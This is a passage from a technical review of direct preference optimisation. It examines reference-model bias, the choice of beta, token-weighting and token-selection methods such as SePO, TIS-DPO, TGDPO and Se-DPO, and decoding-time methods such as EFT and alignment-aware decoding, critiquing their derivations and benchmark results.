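Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of the pairs in their data violate the condition at $\beta=0.1$. This figure depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. The average $\Delta r/\beta$ was only 0.20, which implies an average reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would then choose the preferred response barely more than half the time, so the scores were probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale. If people chose every preferred response 90% of the time, $\Delta r/\beta$ would be 22. Assuming $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is normally distributed with the reported spread, about 28% of pairs would then violate the condition.

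Chen and colleagues estimated how often the optimal policy would give the preferred response the higher probability, using the proportions of raters who chose each response. They did this for four public models over a range of $\beta$.

| Model | Trained model | Optimum, worst β | Optimum, median β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 90% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 91% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 67% | 93% |
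| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 91% | 99% |

Most of the shortfall here comes from the gap between the trained models and their own optimum, and only a small part comes from the reference model's bias.

Both sets of figures compare the probabilities of individual texts, which are a poor guide to what a model usually writes. Suppose a model gives a helpful explanation 90% of the time, spread evenly over 1,000 wordings, and says "I don't know" the other 10%. Each wording has a probability of 0.09%, so every comparison with "I don't know" counts as a failure, even though the model usually does what people want. Length has a similar effect, because longer texts have lower probabilities and preferred responses are often longer. Chen and colleagues do not recommend this ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They found that it rises with the win rate early in training, but the two move in opposite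 directions once the model is far from the reference model.

### Choosing β and the reference model

A smaller $\beta$ weakens the influence of the reference model. In the example, w and l become equally likely at a $\beta$ of about 0.75. But a smaller $\beta$ also magnifies every error in the reward. Suppose a model estimates from the labels that 95% of people prefer w, when the true figure is 90%. At $\beta=1$ this error roughly doubles the odds of w, and at $\beta=0.1$ it multiplies them by more than 1,700.

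Errors in the learned reward do the most damage for responses unlike any that people have compared. For example, a third response u might be a string of gibberish that the reference model writes once in a million times. Nobody has judged it, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 5, compared with 2.20 for w and 0 for l. The optimal policy for these learned rewards is as follows.

| β | w | l | u |
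|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 94% | 0.0002% |
| 1 | 32% | 68% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 19% | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.001% | 96% |

Berdoz et al. and Yang et al. both note that the purpose of the KL penalty is to guard against such errors. If the reward were accurate, there would be little reason to keep the penalty, but here the reference model's low probability for u is the only sign that something is wrong with that response. DPO's implicit reward for u is no more trustworthy than a reward model's score, and the DPO loss keeps the model close to the reference only through the responses in the data.

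No single $\beta$ suits every pair. The value at which w overtakes l is $-\Delta r/\delta_{\text{ref}}$, which depends on how strongly people prefer w and how rarely the reference model writes it. Developers compare several values by their win rates, and the decoding-time adjustment described earlier lets them do this approximately without retraining.

One can also improve the reference model. At $\beta=1$, the optimum favours w once the reference model gives it a probability above 10%. But fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses may not achieve this. When Chen and colleagues tried it with several models, the models' ranking accuracy hardly rose. They find this unsurprising, because such training provides no information about which responses are worse.

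SimPO, one of the methods in Yang and colleagues' comparison, drops the reference model from the loss and uses the average log-probability per token as the implicit reward. It scored slightly higher than DPO, so a reference term in the loss is not essential for good results. However, SimPO is not derived from the regularised objective, so the derivation that makes token log-ratios estimates of the soft advantage does not apply to it.

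Another option is to train in rounds, using the model from one round as the reference model for the next. In the example, a second round at $\beta=1$ multiplies the odds of w by 9 again and raises its probability to 0.81, the same as one round at $\beta=0.5$. If the reward doesn't change, the two procedures are equivalent and magnify the reward's errors equally. But training in rounds lets people judge the new model's responses between rounds. If u has started to appear, they can reject it before the next round makes it common.

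## Does training on the estimated token-level policy improve alignment?

Models trained using DPO's token log-ratios usually score higher than models trained with DPO alone, but it is much less clear that the log-ratios' accuracy is the reason. Most methods that use them also change the loss in other ways, and token rewards from a weaker or differently trained model sometimes work about as well or better.

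### Selecting tokens

SePO, the method of Yang and colleagues, uses a small DPO model to choose the tokens on which a larger model trains. The small model is called the *oracle*. A token's score is the log of its probability under the oracle divided by its probability under the oracle's own reference model. SePO keeps the 30% of tokens with the highest scores in each preferred response and the 30% with the lowest scores in each rejected one. The larger model $\pi_\theta$ then minimises

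$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\gamma}{n_w}\sum_{i\in K_w}\log\pi_\theta(a_i^w\mid s_i^w)-\frac{\gamma}{n_l}\sum_{i\in K_l}\log\pi_\theta(a_i^l\mid s_i^l)\Big),$$

where $K_w$ and $K_l$ are the selected tokens, $n_w$ and $n_l$ are their numbers, and $\gamma$ sets the scale. There is no reference model in this loss, so it resembles SimPO restricted to some of the tokens.

Yang and colleagues trained oracles of about 1 billion parameters on the 61,135 comparisons in UltraFeedback, then used them to train five models of the same size or larger on the same data. The table gives percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length.

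| Model | Before | DPO | SimPO | SePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 3.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 11.8 | 14.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.4 | 7.8 | 13.6 | 14.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 8.4 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 17.5 |

SePO scored highest in every comparison, but for the two Llama 2 models, SimPO, which trains on every token, achieved most of the same gain over DPO. In a test of the selection rate, Llama 2 7B's win rate rose from 8.4% to 14.8% as the share of selected tokens rose from 10% to 50%, then stayed near 14.7% at higher rates. Selecting half the tokens worked about as well as using nearly all of them, but no better. It also doesn't halve the compute needed for training, because the model still has to process the whole text to compute the selected tokens' probabilities.

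The quality of the oracle affected the results. With a 410-million-parameter oracle, Pythia 6.9B, which is 16.8 times larger, reached 13.0%. That is only 0.2 points above DPO, and sampling error alone is roughly one point on this 805-question benchmark. A 1.4-billion-parameter oracle raised the figure to 14.8%, while a 70-million-parameter oracle gave 5.7%, barely above the untrained model. Since the loss and the number of selected tokens stayed the same, these differences are good evidence that it matters which tokens SePO keeps. They don't show that a high score means a large soft advantage, because a larger oracle may simply be better at avoiding tokens that are harmful to train on.

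### Does a smaller dataset underestimate the reward?

SePO would take less compute if the oracle could be trained on only part of the data. Yang and colleagues support this with a theorem that the reward DPO learns from a random subset is a pessimistic estimate: for every response, it should on average be at most the reward learned from the full dataset. The proof assumes that the policies trained on all possible subsets average to the policy trained on all the data. Because the logarithm is concave, the average log-probability of a response then cannot exceed the log of its full-data probability.

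The assumption is generally false. A random subset has the right proportion of each label on average, but the policy is not a linear function of those proportions. Suppose the reference model writes a response 1% of the time, and 8 of 10 people prefer it to the only alternative. At $\beta=1$, DPO on all ten labels gives the response a probability of 3.9%. If we leave out one label at random, the probability averages 4.2%. The implicit reward averages 1.38, compared with 1.36 on the full data, so here the subset overestimates the reward on average.

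Even a correct theorem of this kind would have little bearing on SePO, which depends on ranking the tokens within a response correctly. A reward can be too low for every token and still rank the wrong one first. In the experiments, an oracle trained on 70% of UltraFeedback brought Llama 2 7B to 13.7%, close to the result with the full dataset. When the oracle was trained on less than half the data, the same model scored lower than it had before training, and Llama 2 13B did so when the oracle had less than 70%. A moderate subset can therefore be far too small, and the theorem does not account for this.

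### Selecting tokens without a DPO model

*ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) selects tokens without an oracle. It keeps the tokens whose probability under the model being trained is below the average for the response, and applies the SimPO loss to them. In one example, the prompt asks for the first of five numbers in descending order, and the rejected response ends with the wrong answer, 1. The model gives that token a low probability, so ConfPO keeps it but skips predictable continuations such as the second digit of 22.

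The argument for this rule is that a few tokens account for most of the gradient, and that these are mostly tokens to which the model assigns low probability. That pattern follows largely from how a language model computes probabilities. If a token has probability $p$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the logits has a length between $1-p$ and $\sqrt2\,(1-p)$. A token with probability 0.99 therefore contributes little to the gradient, whether or not people care about it. So the correlation between low confidence and large gradients isn't evidence that people care about the low-confidence tokens.

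Yoon and colleagues nevertheless report that ConfPO beats training on all tokens with several models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, without extra computation. Selecting tokens can therefore help without estimating the soft advantage. The two rules may also pick many of the same tokens. A token's log-ratio can be large and positive only if the reference model gave it a low probability, so the tokens SePO keeps in preferred responses tend to be unlikely under the reference model.

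Both methods also divide the loss by the number of selected tokens instead of the length of the response. If they keep 30% of the tokens, each of those tokens has 3.3 times the weight it would have in a loss averaged over the whole response. Training on a random selection of the same size, with the same loss, would separate the effect of this larger weight from the effect of choosing the right tokens.

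### What does a weight on a token do?

Other methods keep all the tokens and weight their log-ratios. With $\ell_t$ for the token log-ratio of the model in training, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t w_t^w\,\ell_t^w-\sum_t w_t^l\,\ell_t^l\Big).$$

Unequal weights stop the soft values from cancelling, as DMPO's weights on turns do. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ therefore generally does not minimise the loss that these methods define using the DPO estimate of it, even with perfect data.

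A large weight can also have opposite effects, depending on the data. Suppose a response has two tokens with weights 3 and 1, and a comparison requires their weighted log-ratios to sum to 1. If the log-ratios start at zero and training can adjust each one separately, small gradient steps lead to log-ratios of 0.3 and 0.1, so the heavily weighted token moves three times as far. But if further comparisons require each weighted log-ratio to be 0.5, the log-ratios must be about 0.17 and 0.5. The heavily weighted token then moves only a third as far, because its weight acts like a $\beta$ three times as large.

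Real preference data are much closer to the first case, with one label per pair and few pairs per prompt. This is probably why weighting changes the important tokens most, as its designers intend.

### TIS-DPO

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, take their weights from a pair of models, $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$, with opposite preferences. The weight of a token is

$$w_t=\exp\Big(\mu\,\operatorname{clamp}\Big(\log\frac{\pi^+(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi^-(a_t\mid s_t)},\,-0.5,\,1.5\Big)\Big),$$

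where clamping replaces any value outside the range with the nearer limit. In preferred responses $\mu=1$, so tokens that $\pi^+$ favours count for more. In rejected responses $\mu=-1$, so they count for less. The loss also contains the KL terms of TDPO, with the same weights.

Liu and colleagues justify the token weights in TIS-DPO by arguing that data would be ideal for DPO if the next token had the same expected reward at every prefix. They treat the real data as a distorted sample of this ideal data and derive the weights from importance sampling, which estimates averages under one distribution from samples of another. To show that equal rewards are ideal, they prove an upper limit on the chance that a preferred response has a lower average token reward than the rejected one. This limit rises when token rewards can vary more. But a higher limit doesn't mean the chance is higher, so the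 claim about ideal data remains an assumption.

They built the two models in three ways. The first gives the same model opposite instructions, such as to be a harmless or a harmful assistant. The second fine-tunes one copy on the preferred responses and another on the rejected ones. The third trains one copy with DPO and another with DPO on swapped labels. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons. Safety is the percentage of responses to harmful requests that a classifier labelled safe, and helpfulness is a reward model's score.

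| Method | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4 | 7.9 |
| TIS-DPO, all weights equal | 74.9 | 7.8 |
| TIS-DPO, random weights | 21 | 6.5 |
| TIS-DPO, opposite instructions | 75.9 | 8.0 |
| TIS-DPO, fine-tuned pair | 89.6 | 7.8 |
| TIS-DPO, DPO pair | 96.7 | 8.0 |

These are the largest gains of any method in this section, and they disappear when the weights are equal, so the estimated weights must be responsible. Removing the KL terms lowered safety only to 95.3%. The scores for opposite instructions are less certain, because on both datasets they match TDPO's exactly in everything except the win rate, and this match may be a copying error.

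It is less certain whether the weights help because they identify the right tokens. The random weights were numbers between −0.5 and 1.5, so about a quarter would be negative and would train their tokens in the wrong direction. The estimated weights are always positive. Their maximum is also higher in preferred responses (4.5) than in rejected ones (1.6), so they can shift the emphasis from suppressing bad responses to reinforcing good ones. Liu and colleagues found that the weighted reward of preferred responses rose during training on summaries, whereas the reward fell under DPO. Shuffling the estimated weights among the tokens of each response would test the two explanations, because it would keep the sizes of the weights but remove the information about which weight belongs to which token.

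The score from the DPO pair also differs from the soft advantage, because the model with swapped labels estimates the best policy for the negated reward. A token's score therefore combines how much it improves the best prospects with how much it improves the worst ones. In the proof example, opening with *a* has a log-ratio of 0.69 against the reference model but only 0.14 against an optimal policy for the negated reward. That policy also makes *a* more likely than the reference model does, since opening with *a* can lead to failure.

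### TGDPO

*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first trains a model with ordinary DPO and records its token log-ratios, $\hat r_t$. It then trains again from the start, weighting each token by $1+\alpha\hat r_t$ in preferred responses and $1-\alpha\hat r_t$ in rejected ones. A token that DPO made more likely thus counts more in a preferred response and less in a rejected one.

Their derivation optimises each token for its own reward alone, treating the prefixes as given. This leaves a normaliser at every prefix, and the normalisers do not cancel between two responses. Zhu and colleagues remove the leftover term with a theorem: because the term does not depend on the policy, the predicted probability of one observed choice increases in the same directions with or without it.

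This is true for a single comparison that always gets the same label, but not for a dataset. Suppose 75% of people prefer the first response and the leftover term is 1. The weighted difference in log-ratios should then be $\ln3-1\approx0.10$. If the term is dropped, training fits the difference to 1.10 instead. By the same theorem, one could add any constant to the DPO loss, and the paper uses the theorem to derive SimPO's margin. However, a margin changes the optimum whenever the labels disagree, as it did for constrained preference optimisation.

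The cleanest test used Llama 3.2 3B, where DPO and TGDPO had the same $\beta$ and learning rate. TGDPO raised the win rate from 29.6% to 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 23.2% to 25.4% on Arena-Hard. For Llama 3 8B, the gains are harder to attribute to the method. With the printed settings of $\alpha=0.5$ and a $\beta$ of 0.01 for the token rewards, a token whose probability DPO doubled has a weight of $1+0.5\times0.01\times\ln2\approx1.003$. Even a hundredfold increase gives only 1.02. With weights so close to one, TGDPO should behave almost exactly like DPO at $\beta=0.1$, the value TGDPO used in its own loss. Yet on AlpacaEval 2, DPO at that $\beta$ scored 34.8% and TGDPO scored 43.9%. Either the code scales the rewards differently from the formula, or something else produced the difference.

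### Se-DPO

TIS-DPO and TGDPO compute their weights before training. In Se-DPO, Zhao and colleagues instead update them at every step, arguing that the log-ratios change as the model learns. A neural network with 16 hidden units computes each token's weight, or *credit*, from the size of the token's current log-ratio and the reference model's uncertainty at that position. Credits within a response always average one, and for the first 4% of training they all equal one.

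The theory behind this assumes that each log-ratio is a noisy measurement of a true token reward. If the weighted sum of the rewards' absolute values is held fixed, the credits that minimise the noise are proportional to each reward's absolute value divided by the variance of its noise. But holding that sum fixed does not preserve the response's total reward. For example, if two tokens have rewards of 3 and −2, the total is 1, but credits proportional to absolute value (1.2 and 0.8) give a weighted total of 2.

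The derivation also contains a mistake. Zhao and colleagues let the penalty weight $\beta_t$ vary between tokens and define the credit as $c_t=\beta/\beta_t$, so a high credit means a weak penalty. Their formula for the reward implies that the log-ratio should be divided by the credit, but their loss multiplies it by the credit. At the optimum, a high credit would therefore keep a token closer to the reference model, which is the opposite of what they intend. Their interpretation fits only the situation described above, where the data leave the individual tokens undetermined and a larger weight means larger updates.

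The network that sets the credits minimises the same preference loss as the language model. It can lower this loss with any credits that widen the gap between preferred and rejected training responses, whether or not those credits reflect the importance of the tokens.

The table compares the methods on Llama 3 8B, using preferred responses chosen by the reward model ArmoRM. MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, and a judge model scores the answers out of 10.

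| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.6 | not reported | 21.4 | 7.9 |
| DPO | 40.8 | 38.2 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| SimPO | 37.0 | 41.2 | 28.1 | 7.8 |
| Fixed credits | 41.2 | not reported | 38.3 | 8.1 |
| TGDPO | 42.5 | 40.1 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6 | 47.4 | 43.3 | 6.9 |

Se-DPO leads clearly on the first three measures. The unadjusted scores for DPO, SimPO and TGDPO are identical to those Zhu and colleagues published, which suggests they come from the earlier paper. If so, differences in how the two groups ran the benchmarks could account for part of the lead.

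Zhao and colleagues cite the fixed-credits row as support for their main claim, that credits should evolve during training. But for this version they computed the credits once, after 4% of training, and then froze them. The log-ratios are still small at that point, and they describe early estimates as noisy. The result shows that very early credits are of little use. A fairer comparison would freeze credits from a fully trained DPO model.

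### Teaching another model

A DPO model gives a whole distribution over the next token at each prefix, and a student model can learn from all of it. AlignDistil, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlignDistil*, propose, starts from the regularised objective with the DPO model's implicit reward in the place of a reward model's score. If $\beta_0$ is the penalty weight used in DPO and $\beta$ the new one, write $\lambda=\beta_0/\beta$. The teacher's logits at each prefix are

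$$z_{\text{teacher}}=\lambda\,z_{\text{DPO}}+(1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{ref}},$$

and the student minimises its KL divergence from the teacher, summed over the prefixes of its own responses. When $\lambda$ is above one, the teacher goes further from the reference model than the DPO model does.

Zhang and colleagues state that this training is equivalent to maximising the original objective. That holds only when $\lambda=1$. For any student $\pi$, the objective equals

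$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_t\log C(s_t),$$

where $C(s)$ is the sum over tokens of $\pi_{\text{DPO}}(a\mid s)^\lambda\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)^{1-\lambda}$. The theorem leaves out the last term. This term depends on which prefixes the student reaches, so it affects the best choice of earlier tokens. The teacher is in fact the same token-by-token mixture as in the decoding-time adjustment discussed earlier, so even a perfect student would reproduce that method's error.

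The full method also replaces the teacher's reference model with a DPO model trained on swapped labels. It does this because implicit rewards tend to be less accurate than those of ordinary reward models, and contrasting the two DPO models generalised better. It also chooses the strength of the extrapolation separately for each token. Zhang and colleagues report better results than existing methods on AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, and faster learning than when each response or token receives a single number as its reward. The faster learning is plausible because the student learns about every possible next token at each prefix, not only the one it wrote.

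A student benefits from the teacher's choice of token only if it can continue roughly as the teacher would. In the proof example, a small student that can never complete more than one proof in five should not learn the teacher's preference for opening with a. This is a particular concern for advantage-guided distillation (ADPA), which uses a DPO teacher's token advantages to train small models. Training the student on the later tokens as well helps only as far as it has the capacity to learn them. One could instead compute the advantages with a DPO model of the student's size, but that teacher would be less capable.

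The teacher also has to score text that it did not generate. DPO trained it on the responses in the preference data, and implicit rewards can be wrong when only the wording changes. Extrapolation magnifies such errors. If the DPO model wrongly doubles a token's probability ratio, a teacher with $\lambda=3$ multiplies it by eight before normalising. AlignDistil can also train on a fixed set of responses, which takes less compute and gives the teacher text closer to its training data. But the student then trains on prefixes that it may never reach when generating its own responses.

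### Token rewards for reinforcement learning

Reinforced Token Optimization, which Zhong and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a model using PPO with token-level rewards from DPO, instead of a single score at the end of each response. If the token rewards are the DPO model's log-ratios, they add up to its implicit reward for the response. The optimal policy is therefore the same as if the whole reward came at the end, and any benefit must come from making it easier to learn which of several hundred tokens helped.

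There is a limit to what such training can achieve. With $\lambda=1$, the regularised objective for these rewards is exactly

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{DPO}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

so its optimum is the DPO model itself. The same identity connects reinforcement learning to *on-policy distillation*, in which a student imitates a teacher on text the student has written. Minimising the KL divergence from a teacher is the same as maximising the teacher's log-ratio to the reference model, minus the usual penalty. A student that starts from a weaker model can gain a lot from this. But if the trained policy ends up better than the DPO model, the improvement has to come from something else, such as a smaller $\beta$, an additional reward, or training that stops before it reaches the optimum.

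Adding DPO's log-ratios to another reward doesn't always help either. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues described earlier, adding them to a reward for correct answers slightly lowered a small model's accuracy in maths.

### Other explanations for the gains

If accurate token rewards caused the improvements, better rewards should lead to better models. Some results fit this, such as those for larger SePO oracles, but two experiments with TGDPO do not. Zhu and colleagues took token rewards from two DPO models, which scored 34.8% and 41.7% on AlpacaEval 2. The models trained with these rewards scored 42.8% and 43.9% respectively, and both scored 34.3% on Arena-Hard. They present this as robustness, which is a practical advantage, but it also means the quality of the estimate had little influence.

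Another test of TGDPO started from a version of Llama 3 8B without earlier preference training. TGDPO reached 12.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with token rewards from DPO and 26.9% with token rewards from SimPO, which have no derivation as soft advantages. The two runs also used different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap, but the result does not support the idea that the gains depend on DPO's particular estimate.

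Regularisation probably contributes to TGDPO's advantage over DPO. When Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B until the loss stopped falling, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped from 41.7% to 30.7%, while TGDPO's stayed at 43.9%. But their tuned settings used a $\beta$ of 0.01 for DPO and 0.1 for TGDPO. To reach the same low loss at the smaller $\beta$, the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities has to change ten times as much. DPO would then end up much further from the reference model even if token weights had no effect.

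SePO's results with older, lower-quality data can be interpreted in a similar way. Training on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons with DPO lowered Llama 2 13B's win rate on Arena-Hard from 12.0% to 10.6%, while training with SePO raised it to 13.6%. Yang and colleagues conclude that SePO picks out the useful tokens in weak data. SePO may also do better than DPO simply because training on fewer tokens limits the harm from weak data. Training on randomly selected tokens would again help to distinguish these explanations.

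Length explains only part of Se-DPO's gain. Its responses on AlpacaEval 2 were 21% longer than DPO's, and judge models often score longer answers higher, but Se-DPO still led by 9 points after the adjustment for length. Extra computation cannot explain much of the gain, since Se-DPO took only 7% longer to train than DPO. The other methods need more computation, because TGDPO requires a complete DPO run before its own training begins and the best version of TIS-DPO requires two. A fair baseline would give DPO the same amount of computation, for example through a second round of training with fresh comparisons.

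The models also improved on some benchmarks but not others. On MT-Bench, Se-DPO scored below the Llama 3 8B model it was trained from. With another reward model choosing the responses, it averaged more than 9 on writing, role-play, science and the humanities, but 4.6 on coding, 4.5 on reasoning and 3.9 on maths. SePO had a milder form of this weakness, beating its competitors in only 40% of comparisons on maths and coding. Yang and colleagues suggest that training on scattered tokens interrupts the chain of reasoning. If so, the tokens with small log-ratios, which these methods neglect, may matter most in tasks where each step depends on the one before.

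## Does guiding generation with the estimated policy improve responses?

Developers can use a DPO model's probabilities to guide generation without further training. This often improves responses, and choosing tokens by their log-ratio has given some of the largest gains. But the estimate is unreliable for text to which the models assign low probability, and searching too widely for high scores can make responses worse.

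### Searching for likely responses

Unlike ordinary generation, a search compares several continuations before choosing one. Many search methods train a separate value function to judge unfinished text. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues showed that a search does not need this separate function if the model equals $\pi^*$.

Suppose a search looks $K$ tokens ahead of the prompt. It seeks tokens that earn a high reward, lead to a prefix with a high soft value, and are not too unlikely under the reference model:

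$$\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\Big[r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]+V^*(s_K).$$

The reward of each token equals its log-ratio plus $V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t+1})$. After this substitution the reference probabilities cancel and the soft values telescope, which leaves

$$V^*(s_0)+\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\beta\log\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The first term is the same for every continuation, so the best continuation is the one that $\pi^*$ makes most likely. The published formula gives the first term a minus sign, which does not affect this result.

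The search maximises $r(x,y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over complete responses $y$. This is the regularised return of a model that always writes $y$, so the most likely response under $\pi^*$ is the best choice for a model that must always give the same answer. That response need not have the highest reward. In the earlier example with w and l, the optimal policy writes the preferred response w 32% of the time, but a search for the most likely response always returns l.

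Rafailov and colleagues tested the idea with beam search, which extends a fixed number of the most likely prefixes, or beams, at each step. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, with DPO at three values of $\beta$ and had it summarise 256 Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the results with the summaries people had preferred in the dataset. Five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over a single beam, about as much as other researchers had gained with a trained value function. With more than five beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers.

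Rafailov and colleagues interpret the decline as over-optimisation of the learned reward. A wider search examines more candidates and tends to keep those whose scores are too high by mistake. If all candidates were equally good and their scores had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score among five candidates would be too high by 1.16 on average, and the highest among fifty by 2.25.

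However, the decline may have causes other than a poor estimate. Even with an exact $\pi^*$, a more thorough search could favour responses to which the reference model assigns high probability but which people do not like. The growth in length is also odd, because adding tokens to a response can only lower its probability. Common beam-search software divides the log-probability by the length, which removes this disadvantage and can favour long stretches of predictable text. Running the same search on the reference model would show how much of the decline is unrelated to DPO.

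The benefit of a few beams may not generalise either. Berdoz and colleagues ran ordinary beam search on 3-billion-parameter Llama models trained with DPO on three other datasets and found no meaningful improvement at any number of beams.

Beam search also discards responses before they are finished, so it depends on the scores of prefixes, which DPO does not train directly. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, address this by cutting both responses in each training pair to the length of the shorter one, so that the original label applies to a prefix of the longer response. A reward model ranked the two responses in the same order before and after the cut in 91 to 99% of pairs.

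This change raised the length-adjusted win rate of a DPO-trained Llama 3 8B on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.9% to 28.4%. The version of Llama that already followed instructions well gained less on that benchmark (65.9% to 70.4%), and its score on Arena-Hard fell from 36.3% to 29.1%. Better training on prefixes can evidently help, but these scores measure the trained models' own responses and do not show whether a search over them would be safer.

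### Applying a small model's log-ratios to a large one

Fine-tuning a very large model is expensive. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, fine-tune a small model instead and apply the change in its probabilities to the large one. At each prefix, emulated fine-tuning (EFT) samples from

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{large}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{small, tuned}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{small, untuned}}(a\mid s)}.$$

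Their example is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model answers with a place, but not reliably the right one. The large untuned model can produce the right city but might give the year instead. The table uses invented probabilities to show how the formula combines the two models.

| Next token | Large, untuned | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
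| Correct city | 40% | 25% | 48% | 77% |
| Another city | 10% | 25% | 48% | 19% |
| Year of birth | 50% | 50% | 4% | 4% |

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) uses the same arithmetic and needs only the large model's output probabilities, not its parameters. With 7-billion-parameter proxies, the method closed 88% of the gap between the untuned Llama 2 70B and its official chat version on tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety.

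Mitchell and colleagues tested three families of models on 512 prompts, with GPT-4 as judge. Combining a large untuned model with a small tuned one gave nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that the large tuned model had over the small one. The gains in helpfulness were smaller. GPT-4 and human raters agreed only 61% of the time on whether a response contained a factual error, although GPT-4 was right in 77% of the 30 disagreements the researchers checked.

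These results provide little evidence about DPO's estimate. The formula works with any tuned model, and those in the main experiments came from supervised training or reinforcement learning rather than DPO.

EFT wrongly assumes that the reference model and the model being guided have the same prospects after each token. It carries over the small model's soft values, which causes the error described earlier for a change of base model. Suppose that in the proof example the small model completes one proof in 10,000 and the large model one in ten, and both start by choosing *a* and *b* equally often. Under EFT, the large model then starts with *a* 30% of the time instead of 99.7%. Small models' log-ratios can therefore make a large model less likely to attempt what the small model can rarely do.

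A complete response can be scored correctly whichever model wrote it, because the sum of its log-ratios equals its reward up to a constant for the prompt. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024) comes closer to scoring complete responses. The large model proposes continuations, and the search keeps those with the highest total log-ratio between a small tuned model and its untuned version. The scores of unfinished continuations still depend on the small model's soft values. On AlpacaEval 2, the search raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama 3 70B Instruct against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%, although the small models' own win rates were only about 10%.

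Very unlikely tokens also cause a problem, because dividing by a tiny probability can produce a huge weight. Mitchell and colleagues tried leaving the small tuned model's probabilities unchanged for tokens outside its most likely 95%. This reduced factual errors per response only from 0.300 to 0.289, and stricter limits raised them to about 0.35.

### Choosing tokens by log-ratio

Alignment-aware decoding (AAD), the method of Berdoz and colleagues, uses a DPO model with its own reference model. At each prefix it picks the token with the highest log-ratio, but only among tokens that the DPO model finds plausible:

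$$a_t=\arg\max_{a\in C(s_t)}\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(a\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s_t)},\qquad C(s)=\Big\{a:\pi_{\text{DPO}}(a\mid s)\ge\alpha\max_{a'}\pi_{\text{DPO}}(a'\mid s)\Big\}.$$

The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.1, so a candidate must have at least a tenth of the probability of the most likely token.

Without this filter, the method typically produces nonsense. If training raises a token's probability from one in a hundred million to one in a million, its ratio is 100, far above the ratio of 2 for a token that rises from 40% to 80%. DPO's data contain almost no information about such rare tokens, so their ratios are mostly error. Tokens that grammar requires have log-ratios near zero, so almost any other token could outscore them. With $\alpha=0.1$, the filter removes every other candidate when one token has a probability above 91%.

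Picking by log-ratio removes much of the reference model's bias. In the example with w and l, both responses pass the filter and AAD always produces w, whereas greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token, always produces l. But the filter would exclude w if the reference model produced it less than about 1.1% of the time. The soft values also keep some of the reference model's influence. When that model completes only one proof in 10,000, AAD picks the partial answer, even though a completed proof would receive five times the reward.

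Berdoz and colleagues trained DPO models on a tenth of the comparisons in each of six datasets, then scored responses with reward models trained on much more data. AAD had the highest average reward for all four models on every dataset. They also tested public OLMo 2 models with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and asked 40 people to compare responses from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives AAD's win rates in per cent. The best-of-two method generates two responses and keeps the one that a reward model prefers. The EFT variant multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by the fourth power of the ratio of the DPO model's probability to the reference model's.

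| AAD compared with | OLMo 2 7B, GPT-4 Turbo | OLMo 2 13B, GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3B, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, greedy | 91.6 | 93.9 | 71.7 |
| DPO model, greedy | 71.5 | 75.2 | 58.7 |
| Best of two | 64.6 | 65.2 | 73.5 |
| EFT variant | 58.1 | 55.8 | 70.8 |

AAD did better than the alternatives in evaluations by both judge models and people, but the size of the gain is less certain. For the Llama model, the reward model scored AAD above greedy DPO in 72% of comparisons, while people preferred it in 58.7%. Even if a quarter of the human study's 502 judgements compared AAD with greedy DPO, the standard error would be about 4 points, so the human result is only just distinguishable from an even split. People also ranked best of two last, although the reward model placed it above greedy DPO. A method that optimises a learned reward may do better when evaluated with another learned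 reward than when judged by people.

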